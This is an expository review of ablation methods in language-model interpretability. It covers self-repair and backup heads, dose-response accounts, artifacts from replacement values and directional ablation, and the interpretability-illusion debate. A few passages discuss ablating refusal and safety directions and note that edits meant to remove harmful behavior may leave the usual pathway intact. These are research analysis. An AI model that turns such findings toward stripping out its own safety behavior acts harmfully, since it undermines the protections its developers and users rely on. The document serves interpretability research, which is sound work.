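The best-known case of compensation in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper examines how GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, identifies who receives something. In one of its sentences, Mary and John visit a store, John hands over a drink, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. The correct answer is always the name that appears only once, in this case "Mary". The intact model scored the correct name higher than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference across all cases was 3.56 logits, which are the scores a model gives tokens before converting them into probabilities.

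Three heads, which the team called name movers, attended to "Mary" and copied that name to the output. The team ablated all three at once by replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removed information about which name to produce but kept the information that the answer should be a name. The model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%.

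The eight heads with the most direct influence on the output after the knockout are called "backup name movers." Before the knockout, four of them closely resembled the name movers, two copied both names equally, and two copied the wrong name. Some backups were therefore already doing work similar to that of the lost heads, which suggests redundancy, while others changed what they did, which is rebalancing.

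The account was still incomplete after the team found the backups. They identified a circuit of 26 heads that alone reproduced 87% of the model's preference. If the circuit contained everything relevant, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should have had similar effects. The effects were similar for random sets of heads, but a deliberate search found sets for which they differed by up to 3.09 logits, almost the model's entire preference, so parts outside the circuit could evidently perform much of its function.

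Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it can't rely too heavily on any of them. A year later, other researchers found compensation in a model trained without dropout.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge, such as knowing that Honus Wagner played baseball. They ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output at the last token of the prompt with its output from a different prompt.

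They measured each layer's importance in two ways. Its *direct effect* is what its own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer, with every other layer held fixed. Its *total effect* is how much that score falls when the layer is ablated and later layers can change in response. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer should also disrupt the later layers that depend on its output.

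Two changes in later layers explained the difference. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the right answer. The team named this the Hydra effect. The late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less after the ablation. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score, so ablating a layer that directly contributed 1 logit would lower the final score by only about 0.3 logits.

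These results rule out dropout as a general explanation, but McGrath and colleagues could only guess at another. One guess is that training occasionally breaks a component, so models with some tolerance for damage do better. They also did not determine whether later layers replaced only the lost contribution to the answer or also other information the ablated layer would have provided.

### Repair of single heads

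Ablating a whole layer is a large disturbance, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of language. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single attention heads in models of several sizes and families, while the models processed ordinary text. They used a million tokens for most of the smaller models. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the ablated head's direct effect

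If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating the head removes all of that, the direct effect changes by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

On average, many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, even on the 2% of tokens where each head mattered most. But the repair was incomplete and varied too much for a single percentage to describe it. On some tokens, almost none of the loss from removing a head was repaired. On others, later parts of the model more than made up for the loss, so the model predicted the right token better without the head.

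Part of the repair came from rescaling by normalization, which Rushing and Nanda cautiously estimate could offset around 30% of a head's direct effect. Another part came from what they call anti-erasure. Suppose one head adds 1.0 to the right token's logit and a later neuron that responds to the head subtracts 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. If researchers ablate the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0. The formula gives a self-repair of 0.7, although no other component has taken over the head's function.

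A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per MLP layer, the last-layer neuron that compensated most offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases studied. But different neurons compensated on different prompts. For a head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair.

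Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative explanation for the backup heads. Perhaps many heads can do the same task, and whichever comes first removes the signal that the task still needs doing. Ablating that head leaves the signal in place, and a later head responds to it. In support of this, they found that the backup heads began to copy names when given the activations that the name movers normally receive. Other heads, including induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, don't seem to have backups. Rushing and Nanda stress that this evidence is preliminary. They had originally assumed that self-repair was purposeful, and became less sure after finding that normalization alone could produce it.

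### Every ablation as a dose

Each of these experiments compares a part's normal activity with one or more replacements, without controlling how much each replacement differs from it. Such comparisons can't easily show whether a later part switches on when something goes missing or always responds in proportion to its input. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu tested this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) by changing an internal signal in steps. They conclude that what looks like self-repair is usually a response already present in the intact model.

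Researchers gave four models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) short factual statements and asked whether each was true or false. They paired every true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the difference between the model's answers to the two versions. They called these neurons the core.

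Suppose a core neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m = (a + a′)/2. If researchers set the activation to some other value v, they give the neuron a dose of

λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

At λ = 1, the neuron has its normal value. At λ = −1, it has its partner's value, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between them, where it no longer favors either answer.

The formula also gives the strength of an ordinary ablation. In the numerical example of directional ablation at the start, the average components along r̂ were 7 on one set of prompts and 2 on the other. If we treat these as the values for a matched pair, the midpoint is 4.5, and directional ablation sets both components to 0. For the prompt that started at 7, the dose is 2(0 − 4.5)/(7 − 2) = −1.8, which goes well past its partner's value. For the prompt that started at 2, the dose is 2(0 − 4.5)/(2 − 7) =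 +1.8, which exaggerates its normal signal. The same ablation therefore has opposite effects on the two prompts, and the researcher chose neither dose. Replacing an activation with its average over many prompts has a similar problem. The average dose is 0 if the two kinds of prompt are equally common, but Ahmad and colleagues found individual doses as large as 5.1 in pairs whose two values were close together.

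### Counterweights and relays

The team next measured how later units responded to the dose. They call these units directions, but most were single MLP neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in varying amounts. A unit's contribution E is how much the model's preference for the right answer falls when the unit's activation is swapped for the one it has on the partner statement. The core receives the corresponding dose on both statements. If E is positive, the unit supports the right answer, and if E is negative, the unit opposes it. For doses between −1 and 1, Ahmad and colleagues propose a simple law:

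E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the unit's contribution when the core favors neither answer, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit with a positive γ is a *relay*, which passes on the core's signal, and one with a negative γ is a *counterweight*, which opposes it.

For example, one neuron in layer 23 of Llama lowers the scores of words such as "lie" and "lying". On true statements, its own term is about −0.011 and its γ is about −0.032. These values give the following contributions.

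| Dose λ | State of the core | Neuron's contribution E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | −0.043 |
| ½ | Signal halved | −0.027 |
| 0 | Favors neither answer | −0.011 |
| −½ | Half-strength signal for the wrong answer | +0.005 |
| −1 | Partner's value | +0.021 |

In the intact model, the neuron slightly opposes the right answer. Neutralizing the core raises the neuron's contribution by 0.032, because the neuron opposes the core and now has less to oppose. This rise looks like compensation, but the neuron's role has not changed. When the core favors the wrong answer, the neuron's opposition helps the right one.

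This neuron's effect is tiny compared with Llama's average preference for the right answer, which is nearly 4 logits. Some counterweights have much larger effects. In Gemma, replacing the core's values with its partner's greatly weakened the preference for the right answer, and a single counterweight restored 17% of the loss on true statements and 25% on false ones.

The team fitted each unit's line using doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½. A unit that switched on only when the core's signal fell below some threshold would have deviated from its line. The lines' predictions were typically off by about 9% of a unit's range.

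| Model | Later units tested | Units with a reliable γ | Counterweights | Relays | Variation explained at the new doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 91% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 17 | 14 | 3 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 23 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 65% |

Ahmad and colleagues say that 68 of 81 units follow the law. However, 68 is the number of units whose γ reliably differs from zero, which shows that they respond to the core but not that they respond linearly. The evidence for a linear response comes from the test at two new doses, and it is limited because both lie between doses the team had already used. A slightly curved line also predicted the new results better than a straight one. The data therefore support a smooth and roughly proportional response, which is enough to cast doubt on a sudden switch in these units.

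The models' weights offer further evidence that the response exists before any ablation. The team compared the vector that the core writes with the vectors that each later unit reads. γ tended to be larger in magnitude when these vectors were more closely aligned, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. This comparison can't predict whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay.

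They also varied the dose of two name movers in GPT-2 Small. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five of the backup heads. The largest effect came from a head that suppresses whatever name the model is about to predict. Its γ was −0.89, seven times the size of the next largest. Much of the apparent backup may therefore come from this head suppressing the right name less, rather than from other heads detecting the loss and compensating for it.

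### Where the dose account stops

The law has been tested on two narrow tasks, and the main results come from one of them, a true-or-false answer read from a single token. The team selected units that raise or lower the scores of words about truth and falsehood. Other units may respond differently, and the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about models in general. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses level off, so the line overestimates them. Directional ablation may often produce doses in that range, as it did in the example, where the dose was −1.8.

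The account also does not rule out true backups, parts that contribute nothing in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues say that such parts may exist. Such backups would be evidence against extending the account to all self-repair.

Directional ablation fixes the core's value instead of swapping it. If the core has the same value on true and false statements, a counterweight that reads it gets no information from it about which answer is right. The counterweight can stop opposing the right answer, but it can't start supporting that answer on both kinds of statement unless it gets the information from elsewhere. Much of the support in the swap experiments would therefore be absent after directional ablation.

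The studies of GPT-2 and Chinchilla removed components, so later components could still write the same information along the same direction. Directional ablation at every layer also deletes anything a backup writes along the ablated direction, so the model can compensate only through other directions. Self-repair may therefore be weaker after directional ablation than these studies suggest, but measuring it would require an experiment that ablates directions.

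### Retraining after removal

Removing a concept from a model and then resuming training is the nearest counterpart to reorganization. If the model regains the lost ability, it may have either built a new mechanism or reconnected an old one that survived the removal.

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that standing responses could help explain why models can relearn behavior that developers have tried to remove. Fixing the value of a direction that carries some knowledge does not remove the later units that read it, so training might only have to restore their input. They present this as an untested conjecture.

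The speed at which an ablated model relearns a skill would be informative only when compared with a similar model that never had the skill. If the ablated model needs 100 training steps and the other needs 10,000, something useful probably survived the ablation. If both need 10,000, the ablated model probably had to learn the skill from scratch. Researchers would also have to check whether the restored skill uses the old direction or a new one. Neither result would show how the model worked before the ablation, since retraining may have produced a different solution.

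### Small effects and misplaced credit

Because of compensation, a small ablation effect does not show that a layer has a small role. Suppose one layer contributes 10 logits to an answer, and later parts of the model restore 70% of the loss when it is ablated. Another layer contributes 4 logits, and nothing restores them. Ablation lowers the score by 3 in the first case and by 4 in the second, so ranking the layers by ablation effect puts them in the wrong order of contribution.

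Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a limited problem for finding circuits, because a few parts usually matter far more than the rest, and ablating them still causes clearly larger losses after partial repair. Self-repair is a greater problem for dissociations, which depend on the sizes of two losses. Suppose an ablation directly lowers scores on tasks A and B by 10 points each, but later parts of the model restore 8 points on B. The measured losses are then 10 and 2, and the researcher may conclude that the model uses the direction only for A, although the intact model uses it equally for both tasks.

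*A measured change may also reflect the behavior of the compensating parts.* After Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, the model's answers depended partly on backup heads, some of which copied the wrong name. An account of the name movers inferred from the remaining errors would therefore partly describe the backups. McGrath and colleagues raise the related question of whether to attribute an answer to the layer that produces it in the intact model or to the layers that would produce it if that layer were removed.

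The same uncertainty applies to refusal. In Joad and colleagues' study, many non-safety refusals survived ablation of the safety direction. Other directions may have supported those refusals all along, or may have become more active after the ablation. Comparing their activity before and after ablation would help distinguish these explanations. Wollschläger and colleagues made this comparison for two refusal directions and found that ablating either one weakened the other's expression in later layers, which is the opposite of compensation.

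*Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* cites an argument by Grobstein that also applies to ablations in language models. If a behavior survives a lesion, the remaining circuits must be adequate for it. If the behavior disappears, an adequate circuit may still exist but not work because the lesion has disturbed it. Lesions can therefore prove more easily that a circuit is adequate than that it is necessary.

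Researchers can look for hidden alternatives by ablating parts together, in the spirit of Price and Friston's proposal. If ablating one direction lowers performance by 5 points, ablating another lowers it by 2, and ablating both lowers it by 60, each probably compensated for the loss of the other. Ahmad and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect in models with two core neurons. At low doses, changing both neurons affected the later units more than the sum of the separate effects, because the unchanged neuron still carried part of the signal when the team changed only one.

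## How the intervention itself produces effects

Diaschisis and self-repair occur because a model has lost something it uses. An ablation can also change a behavior that never depended on what the researchers meant to remove. Such an effect is an artifact, because it comes from the ablation method rather than from how the intact model works. Artifacts can make two unrelated abilities appear to share a mechanism.

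### Directions that mix two concepts

Suppose the activation on a prompt is (2, 1). The target behavior depends only on the first coordinate, and an unrelated task depends only on the second. The true direction for the behavior is (1, 0). Ablating it leaves (0, 1), which stops the behavior and doesn't change the unrelated task's input.

However, researchers have to estimate the direction from two sets of prompts, which may also differ in topic. If the sets differ by 4 in the first coordinate and by 3 in the second, the estimated direction is (0.8, 0.6). The component of (2, 1) along it is 2.2, and ablation leaves (0.24, −0.32). The ablation looks successful because the target signal falls by 88%, but the other signal also changes, from 1 to −0.32. If the unrelated task depends on the sign of that signal, the model now gives the opposite answer, even though the two tasks share nothing.

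Much smaller errors can matter too. If the estimated direction is (c, s), ablation changes the second coordinate from x₂ to

c²x₂ − csx₁

The last term contains x₁, the target signal, so the stronger that signal is, the more the ablation changes the signal for the unrelated task. With s = 0.1, the estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the true direction, which most researchers would consider excellent. Ablating it still reduces the unrelated signal from 1 to 0.79 on the activation (2, 1), and to almost zero on (10, 1).

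Random error makes the estimated direction less accurate. If activations have 5,000 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each set, and each set has 100 prompts, the error in the difference of the two averages will have a length of about √(5,000 × 2/100) = 10. If the true difference has a length of 30, the estimate's cosine with it is about 0.95. In this example, the error is spread over thousands of directions, so it barely overlaps with most of them. But real activations vary far more along some directions than others, and the error is largest along the directions with the most variation. Adding prompts reduces random error but not the error caused by a difference in topic between the sets, which researchers can remove only if they think of it and match the sets by topic.

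Ablating a perfectly estimated direction can still remove part of another concept if the model stores the two along overlapping directions. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) studied this overlap in a small network that had to compress 40 features into 12 dimensions. The features were split into two groups of 20, with at most one feature per group active at a time. After training, features in the same group overlapped, while features in different groups were orthogonal. Features that never occur together can share space because they have little opportunity to interfere. In a language model, the possible subjects of a sentence might overlap in the same way, since the subject can't be both Alice and Bob.

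Huang and Hahn found signs of similar structure in GPT-2 Small. They divided its residual stream into subspaces, chosen so that each activation had close neighbors within every subspace. They then copied one subspace at a time between prompts that differed in a single piece of information, such as the previous token. They scored how concentrated the effects were, from 0 if all subspaces had equal effects to near 1 if one had nearly all the effect. The average score was 0.71, compared with 0.21 for random subspaces.

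If the directions for two concepts in such a subspace have a cosine similarity of 0.5, ablating one removes a quarter of the signal that later layers read along the other. This side effect reflects the fact that the intact model stores the two concepts as alternatives. It is not evidence that the same components compute them, or that the behaviors that depend on them have anything else in common.

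### The value that replaces the component

Directional ablation sets a component to zero, but zero has no special role in a transformer. The difference in means gives the distance between two sets of prompts, not their distance from zero. Sets with average components of 7 and 2 differ by 5, as do sets with averages of 57 and 52. In the second case, zeroing moves both sets by more than ten times the distance between them.

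Setting the component to zero can damage abilities on prompts where the target behavior never occurs. Suppose the component is about 2 on all ordinary prompts, and a neuron that helps with grammar adds it to another signal and outputs any excess over 3. If the other signal is 2, the neuron normally outputs about 1, but it outputs nothing once the component is zero. Training set the neuron's threshold with that constant present, so the constant is permissive in Otchy and colleagues' sense, like the input from Nif to the finches' song circuit.

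Researchers can avoid this by choosing a different value, c:

x' = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx − c)

Zero ablation uses c = 0. Mean ablation sets c to the average component over some set of prompts, and with c = 2 the grammar neuron works normally again. The result depends on which prompts are averaged. Averaging equal numbers of prompts from sets with components of 7 and 2 gives 4.5, which is typical of neither set and would shift the component on ordinary prompts by 2.5. Averaging only the ordinary prompts leaves their components roughly unchanged. Each choice also gives a different dose on the scale that Ahmad and colleagues proposed.

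In *optimal ablation*, researchers replace a component's output with the constant that least harms the model's performance on a task. Every constant removes the same information, because the component's output no longer varies with the prompt. If one constant does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from the value itself. For example, if accuracy falls by 30 points with zero ablation, 12 with mean ablation and 5 with optimal ablation, the missing information can account for at most 5 of the 30 points.

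Optimal ablation can also understate a loss, since the best constant may help the model in an unrelated way, such as by making it favor the most common answer. Researchers testing for a dissociation between tasks A and B also need to use the same constant for both, because optimizing it separately for each task means comparing two different lesions.

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which researchers also use for amnesic probing, changes how much they subtract from each activation. Its goal is to make the two sets of prompts indistinguishable to a linear classifier while moving the activations as little as possible, measured by the average squared distance. For a concept with two values, the formula is

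x' = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the two sets' averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. Like directional ablation along the difference in means, LEACE moves activations only along δ and leaves the two sets with equal averages. But directional ablation removes everything along δ, while LEACE uses the other coordinates to work out how much of it is due to the concept.

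Suppose a concept z is either 1 or −1, and a text's formality n is either 3 or −3, independently of z. The first coordinate of the activation is z + n and the second is n. The mean activations for the two values of z differ only in the first coordinate, so δ points along it. Both values of each variable are equally likely, so the overall mean activation is zero, and zero ablation and mean ablation are the same here. For a formal text with z = 1, the activation is (4, 3), and ablation leaves (0, 3). LEACE recovers z by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, then removes z from the first coordinate, which leaves (3, 3). A later layer that reads formality from the first coordinate still gets the right value after LEACE but gets 0 after ablation. The average squared change is 1 for LEACE and 10 for ablation.

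In practice, the covariance matrix is hard to estimate because, with 5,000 coordinates, it has about 12.5 million distinct entries. LEACE also removes only the information a linear classifier could use. It can also change the activations for prompts without the target behavior. Because it preserves the overall average, it moves these activations halfway toward the other set when the two sets are the same size.

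No single ablation method is right for every question, and the choice of method can change the result. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Miller and colleagues in which a circuit's score changed with the ablation method. If a side effect appears under zero ablation but disappears under mean ablation, using zero as the replacement value probably caused it.

### States the model never reaches

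An intervention can produce an unusual activation even when each value in it is ordinary, if those values don't normally occur together. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this for interventions that copy coordinates from one activation to another. Suppose the activations for one class fill a circle of radius 1 centered at (0, 0). Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its center. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes avoids this problem.

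Grant and colleagues also looked for off-distribution states in language models under three common interventions: adding a difference in means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and copying a learned part of the activation between prompts. They compared the resulting activations with the natural ones that the intervention was supposed to imitate, using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points in one set have to move on average to match the points in another. For all three interventions, this distance was greater than the baseline for natural activations. They didn't test directional ablation, but nothing in that method prevents the same problem.

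They call a divergence *harmless* if it doesn't affect the computation a researcher is making a claim about. If the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, any change v with Wv = 0 is harmless to that step, because W(h + v) = Wh. If a later layer uses only the sign of a number, changing the number from 5 to 1 is also harmless, even if the new value creates a combination of activations that never occurs naturally. Whether a change is harmless depends on the claim, because a change that doesn't affect the final answer may still alter an intermediate layer that the researcher is describing.

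A *pernicious* divergence activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs in the same context but affects behavior under the intervention. Grant and colleagues construct a three-neuron network that assigns an input to class A if the neurons' total output is above zero, and otherwise to class B. Natural class-A inputs activate the first or second neuron, and no natural input activates the third. They then steer the class-B inputs by adding the difference between the two class averages. The last column shows the results of ablating that same direction in their network.

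| Input | Total output, intact | Difference added | Direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | 0.25 | – | 0.08 |
| A, case 2 | 0.50 | – | 0.17 |
| B, case 1 | 0 | 0.50, from the third neuron | 0 |
| B, case 2 | 0 | 0.25, from the first neuron | 0.17, from the first neuron |

Steering turns both class-B inputs into class A, so by the usual standard it works perfectly. But for one of them, it works through a neuron that the network never uses to recognize class A, and this can't be detected from behavior alone.

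Ablation produces a different artifact, without activating the third neuron. One class-B input has a negative component along the direction, so setting the component to zero raises it. The network now assigns that input to class A, although the ablation was supposed to remove the evidence for class A. Both real class-A inputs stay in class A with weaker scores. A researcher who saw only the answers would find that the ablation had preserved the correct class-A answers and added a wrong one.

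An intervention can also have effects that appear only in certain contexts, which Grant and colleagues call dormant behavioral changes. They extend their network with a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. After steering, the network classifies one class-B input as A, as intended, when that number is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1, it classifies the input as C, a class the intact network never outputs at those values. Similarly, an ablation could appear to spare an ability but impair it in contexts that researchers didn't test. Testing more kinds of prompt can't rule this out, because researchers can't test every context.

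An intervention can be highly accurate and still move activations away from natural ones. In an artificial task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues trained one set of interventions only to produce the intended answers and another only to stay close to natural activations. Both produced the intended answer more than 99% of the time, but the first set was more than four times as far from the natural activations (0.032 compared with 0.007). When they tested interventions on classes not used in training, those that diverged more tended to be less accurate, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy across 30 training runs. They stress that staying close to natural activations reduces the risk of hidden pathways but can't eliminate it.

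### A dormant pathway in GPT-2

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) report a hidden pathway in a real language model. They first explain the idea with a tiny network that turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the output always equals x. The first hidden value is *disconnected*, meaning that it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning that changing it would change the output, but it is always zero. Only the third value carries x to the output.

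The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected and dormant values and leaves out the one that carries the signal. If we copy the component along it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5, as it would if we had changed the input to 5. The variation in the disconnected value has activated the dormant one.

Directional ablation fails in the same way. For x = 1, removing the component along this direction leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output is 2 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0. The output is also zero for every other x. The intact network sends its whole signal through the third value, which the ablation does not change. The ablation makes the dormant second value negative, which cancels that signal. The usual standard would still count the direction as necessary, because removing it eliminates the network's output.

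Makelov and colleagues looked for such a pathway in GPT-2 Small, again using the sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives something. The model's answer depends partly on whether the recipient's name came first or second. They trained directions with distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until copying the component along it produces a desired output. They chose the output the model would give if the names were in the opposite order, so a successful copy makes the model choose the wrong name.

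They trained one direction inside the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and another in the residual stream just after it. The MLP's last step turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of the input dimensions have no effect on anything that follows. In the table, a fall of 100% means the model no longer preferred the right name on average, and a negative fall means its preference grew.

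| What they copied from the other sentence | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP state | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that the name movers can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

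Copying the entire MLP state made the model slightly more confident in the correct name, so the layer as a whole wasn't passing on the order of the names. But copying just one direction within it cut the model's preference for that name almost in half, and removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. In the residual stream, removing the part that the name movers could not read made little difference.

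Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend working in the residual stream, as most studies of directional ablation do. Everything that later layers receive at a token position passes through it, and Makelov and colleagues found no direction in it that every later component ignores, so the illusion they describe is less likely there. But a direction can still combine a part that the relevant components ignore with a part that they read but that normally stays constant.

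They also tested an intervention with the same formula as directional ablation, x − v(vᵀx), but allowed v to have any length. In the larger model GPT-2 XL, this intervention closely approximated an existing method for editing facts, which can make a model say, for example, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. When they removed the disconnected part of v, the intervention almost completely stopped working, scoring below 0.001 where the maximum is 1. This could explain an earlier finding that the editing method works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. It also counts against inferring that a function is located wherever an intervention on it succeeds.

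Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that the next step ignores, so a faithful direction may also have a large disconnected part. They apply the test to the third hidden value in the tiny network, which does carry the signal. The output weights the hidden values by (0, 2, 1), so the connected part of (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along this shorter vector from the run with x = 5 to the run with x = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the correct direction.

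That result depends on the vector's length. If we first rescale the connected part to length one, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, copying along it gives 5 and the correct direction passes. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the problem worse, but the calculation gives the opposite result. This doesn't show that the test works in the tiny network, because the illusory direction also passes. The output depends on only one direction, so both vectors have the same connected part after rescaling. The tiny network therefore can't show whether the test detects a dormant pathway, though it does illustrate how one works.

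The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions. Wu and colleagues object that the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers there, in a model that gets 91.6% right. In their work on another model, learned directions produced the intended answer around 85% of the time, so they regard 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the change in preference, because several components usually contribute to an answer, and three with effects this large would be enough to change the answer.

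Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two parts that carry the order of the names and cancel each other out. They think this is unlikely, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also became a co-author of the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). That version kept the word "illusion" and added that the effect seems strongest when a direction is fitted too closely to a small dataset.

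The two sides agree on more than their dispute over terminology suggests. Wu and colleagues say that a well-supported case would be interesting evidence of hidden causal structure. Such a case may be evidence of what a model *could* do, but a claim about functional organization concerns what the intact model does. The best evidence about the intact model is the whole-MLP result, which gives no sign that the layer helps.

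### Choosing a direction for its effect

Copying a whole internal state from one run to another transfers everything the model has computed at that point, but copying only part of it can have a larger effect. In the table, copying the residual-stream direction had an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for copying the whole residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that this is common when researchers train a direction, and they explain why.

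Let Δ be the difference between the two runs' states, and let w describe how strongly the output responds to a small change in each coordinate. Copying the whole state changes the output by about wᵀΔ. Copying only the component along a direction d changes it by about

(wᵀd)(dᵀΔ)

If we split the state into orthogonal parts, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. So one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together have an effect in the opposite direction.

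In their example, Δ is (1, 0) and w is (1, 1), so copying the whole state changes the output by 1. Copying only along the direction halfway between the two vectors, about (0.92, 0.38), changes the output by 1.21, and copying along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.21. The two runs have the same second coordinate, but copying along the halfway direction changes that coordinate by 0.35, which affects the output. Copying the whole state doesn't change the second coordinate, because the perpendicular component cancels the change.

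A training method that rewards larger effects will find such slanted directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. At the last state before the output, directions trained with the usual objective exceeded the effect of the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The typical effect was 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. Directions trained instead to match the effect of replacing the whole input typically came within 3% of it. Both sets of directions had the same starting points, so the objective caused most of the excess.

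They could also predict how large the excess might become before training any direction. When all the examples in a task contrast the same two answers, the largest possible effect, as a multiple of the whole state's effect, is about

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the average change in the state and the direction that the output reads. In the example, θ is 45° and the result is 1.21. In real models, the median angle was 79.7°, for which the formula gives 3.3. Most of the change in the state was therefore at right angles to what the output was reading, which leaves a lot of room for slanted directions.

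Inside the six smallest models, trained directions also had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 locations tested. At 4,300 locations, a trained direction changed the output although copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, even together with another part of the same layer. Most of these effects were small, but a map based on them would show the model using information in places where it probably doesn't. Holding the attention weights fixed removed 58% of the excess effect, so much of it ran through attention.

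Tanyel and Ayvaz warn that their numbers don't apply to ablation, because they studied only copied states. Their main comparison doesn't apply either, because copying a whole state gives a meaningful upper reference, while deleting one destroys everything the model has computed there.

The reason for the bias does apply to ablation. To the same approximation, ablating d changes the output by −(wᵀd)(dᵀx), with the entire activation x in place of the difference Δ. The approximation is rougher here, because an activation is usually much larger than the difference between two similar ones. But x also includes everything that the prompts have in common, which gives a direction chosen for its large effect more ways to produce one.

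Suppose the activation is (10, 1) on prompts with the target behavior and (10, 0) on ordinary prompts. The output is the second coordinate, and the first is a constant that doesn't affect it. Ablating the true direction, (0, 1), lowers the output from 1 to 0 on the target prompts and changes nothing on the others. Ablating (0.6, 0.8) lowers it from 1 to −4.44 on the target prompts, more than five times as large a drop, so anyone who chose the direction with the larger effect would choose the wrong one. Most of that drop comes from the ablation mixing the irrelevant constant into the output, which also lowers the output on ordinary prompts from 0 to −4.8.

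Mean ablation would prevent this particular mistake. If we average over equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the first coordinate always equals its mean, so it adds nothing to what the ablation removes. On the target prompts, ablating the true direction then lowers the output by 0.5, while ablating the slanted one lowers it by only 0.32.

This matters more when researchers have more freedom in choosing the direction. A difference in means is calculated from the activations alone. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that, under simplifying assumptions, copying only the component along it has the same effect as copying the whole state. Choosing the most effective of a few dozen such directions introduces some bias, but much less than training a direction that can point anywhere in thousands of dimensions.

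The concern is therefore greater for the additional refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found by searching for directions that produce particular outputs. Some of these may work through pathways that the intact model doesn't use when it refuses, and the test for representational independence would not detect this. Counting each one as a separate mechanism would then overstate how many mechanisms are behind refusal. Tanyel and Ayvaz raise the related possibility that an edit trained to remove a harmful behavior might suppress it through a pathway the model doesn't normally use for that behavior, and leave the usual pathway in place.

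## Telling a shared mechanism from an artifact

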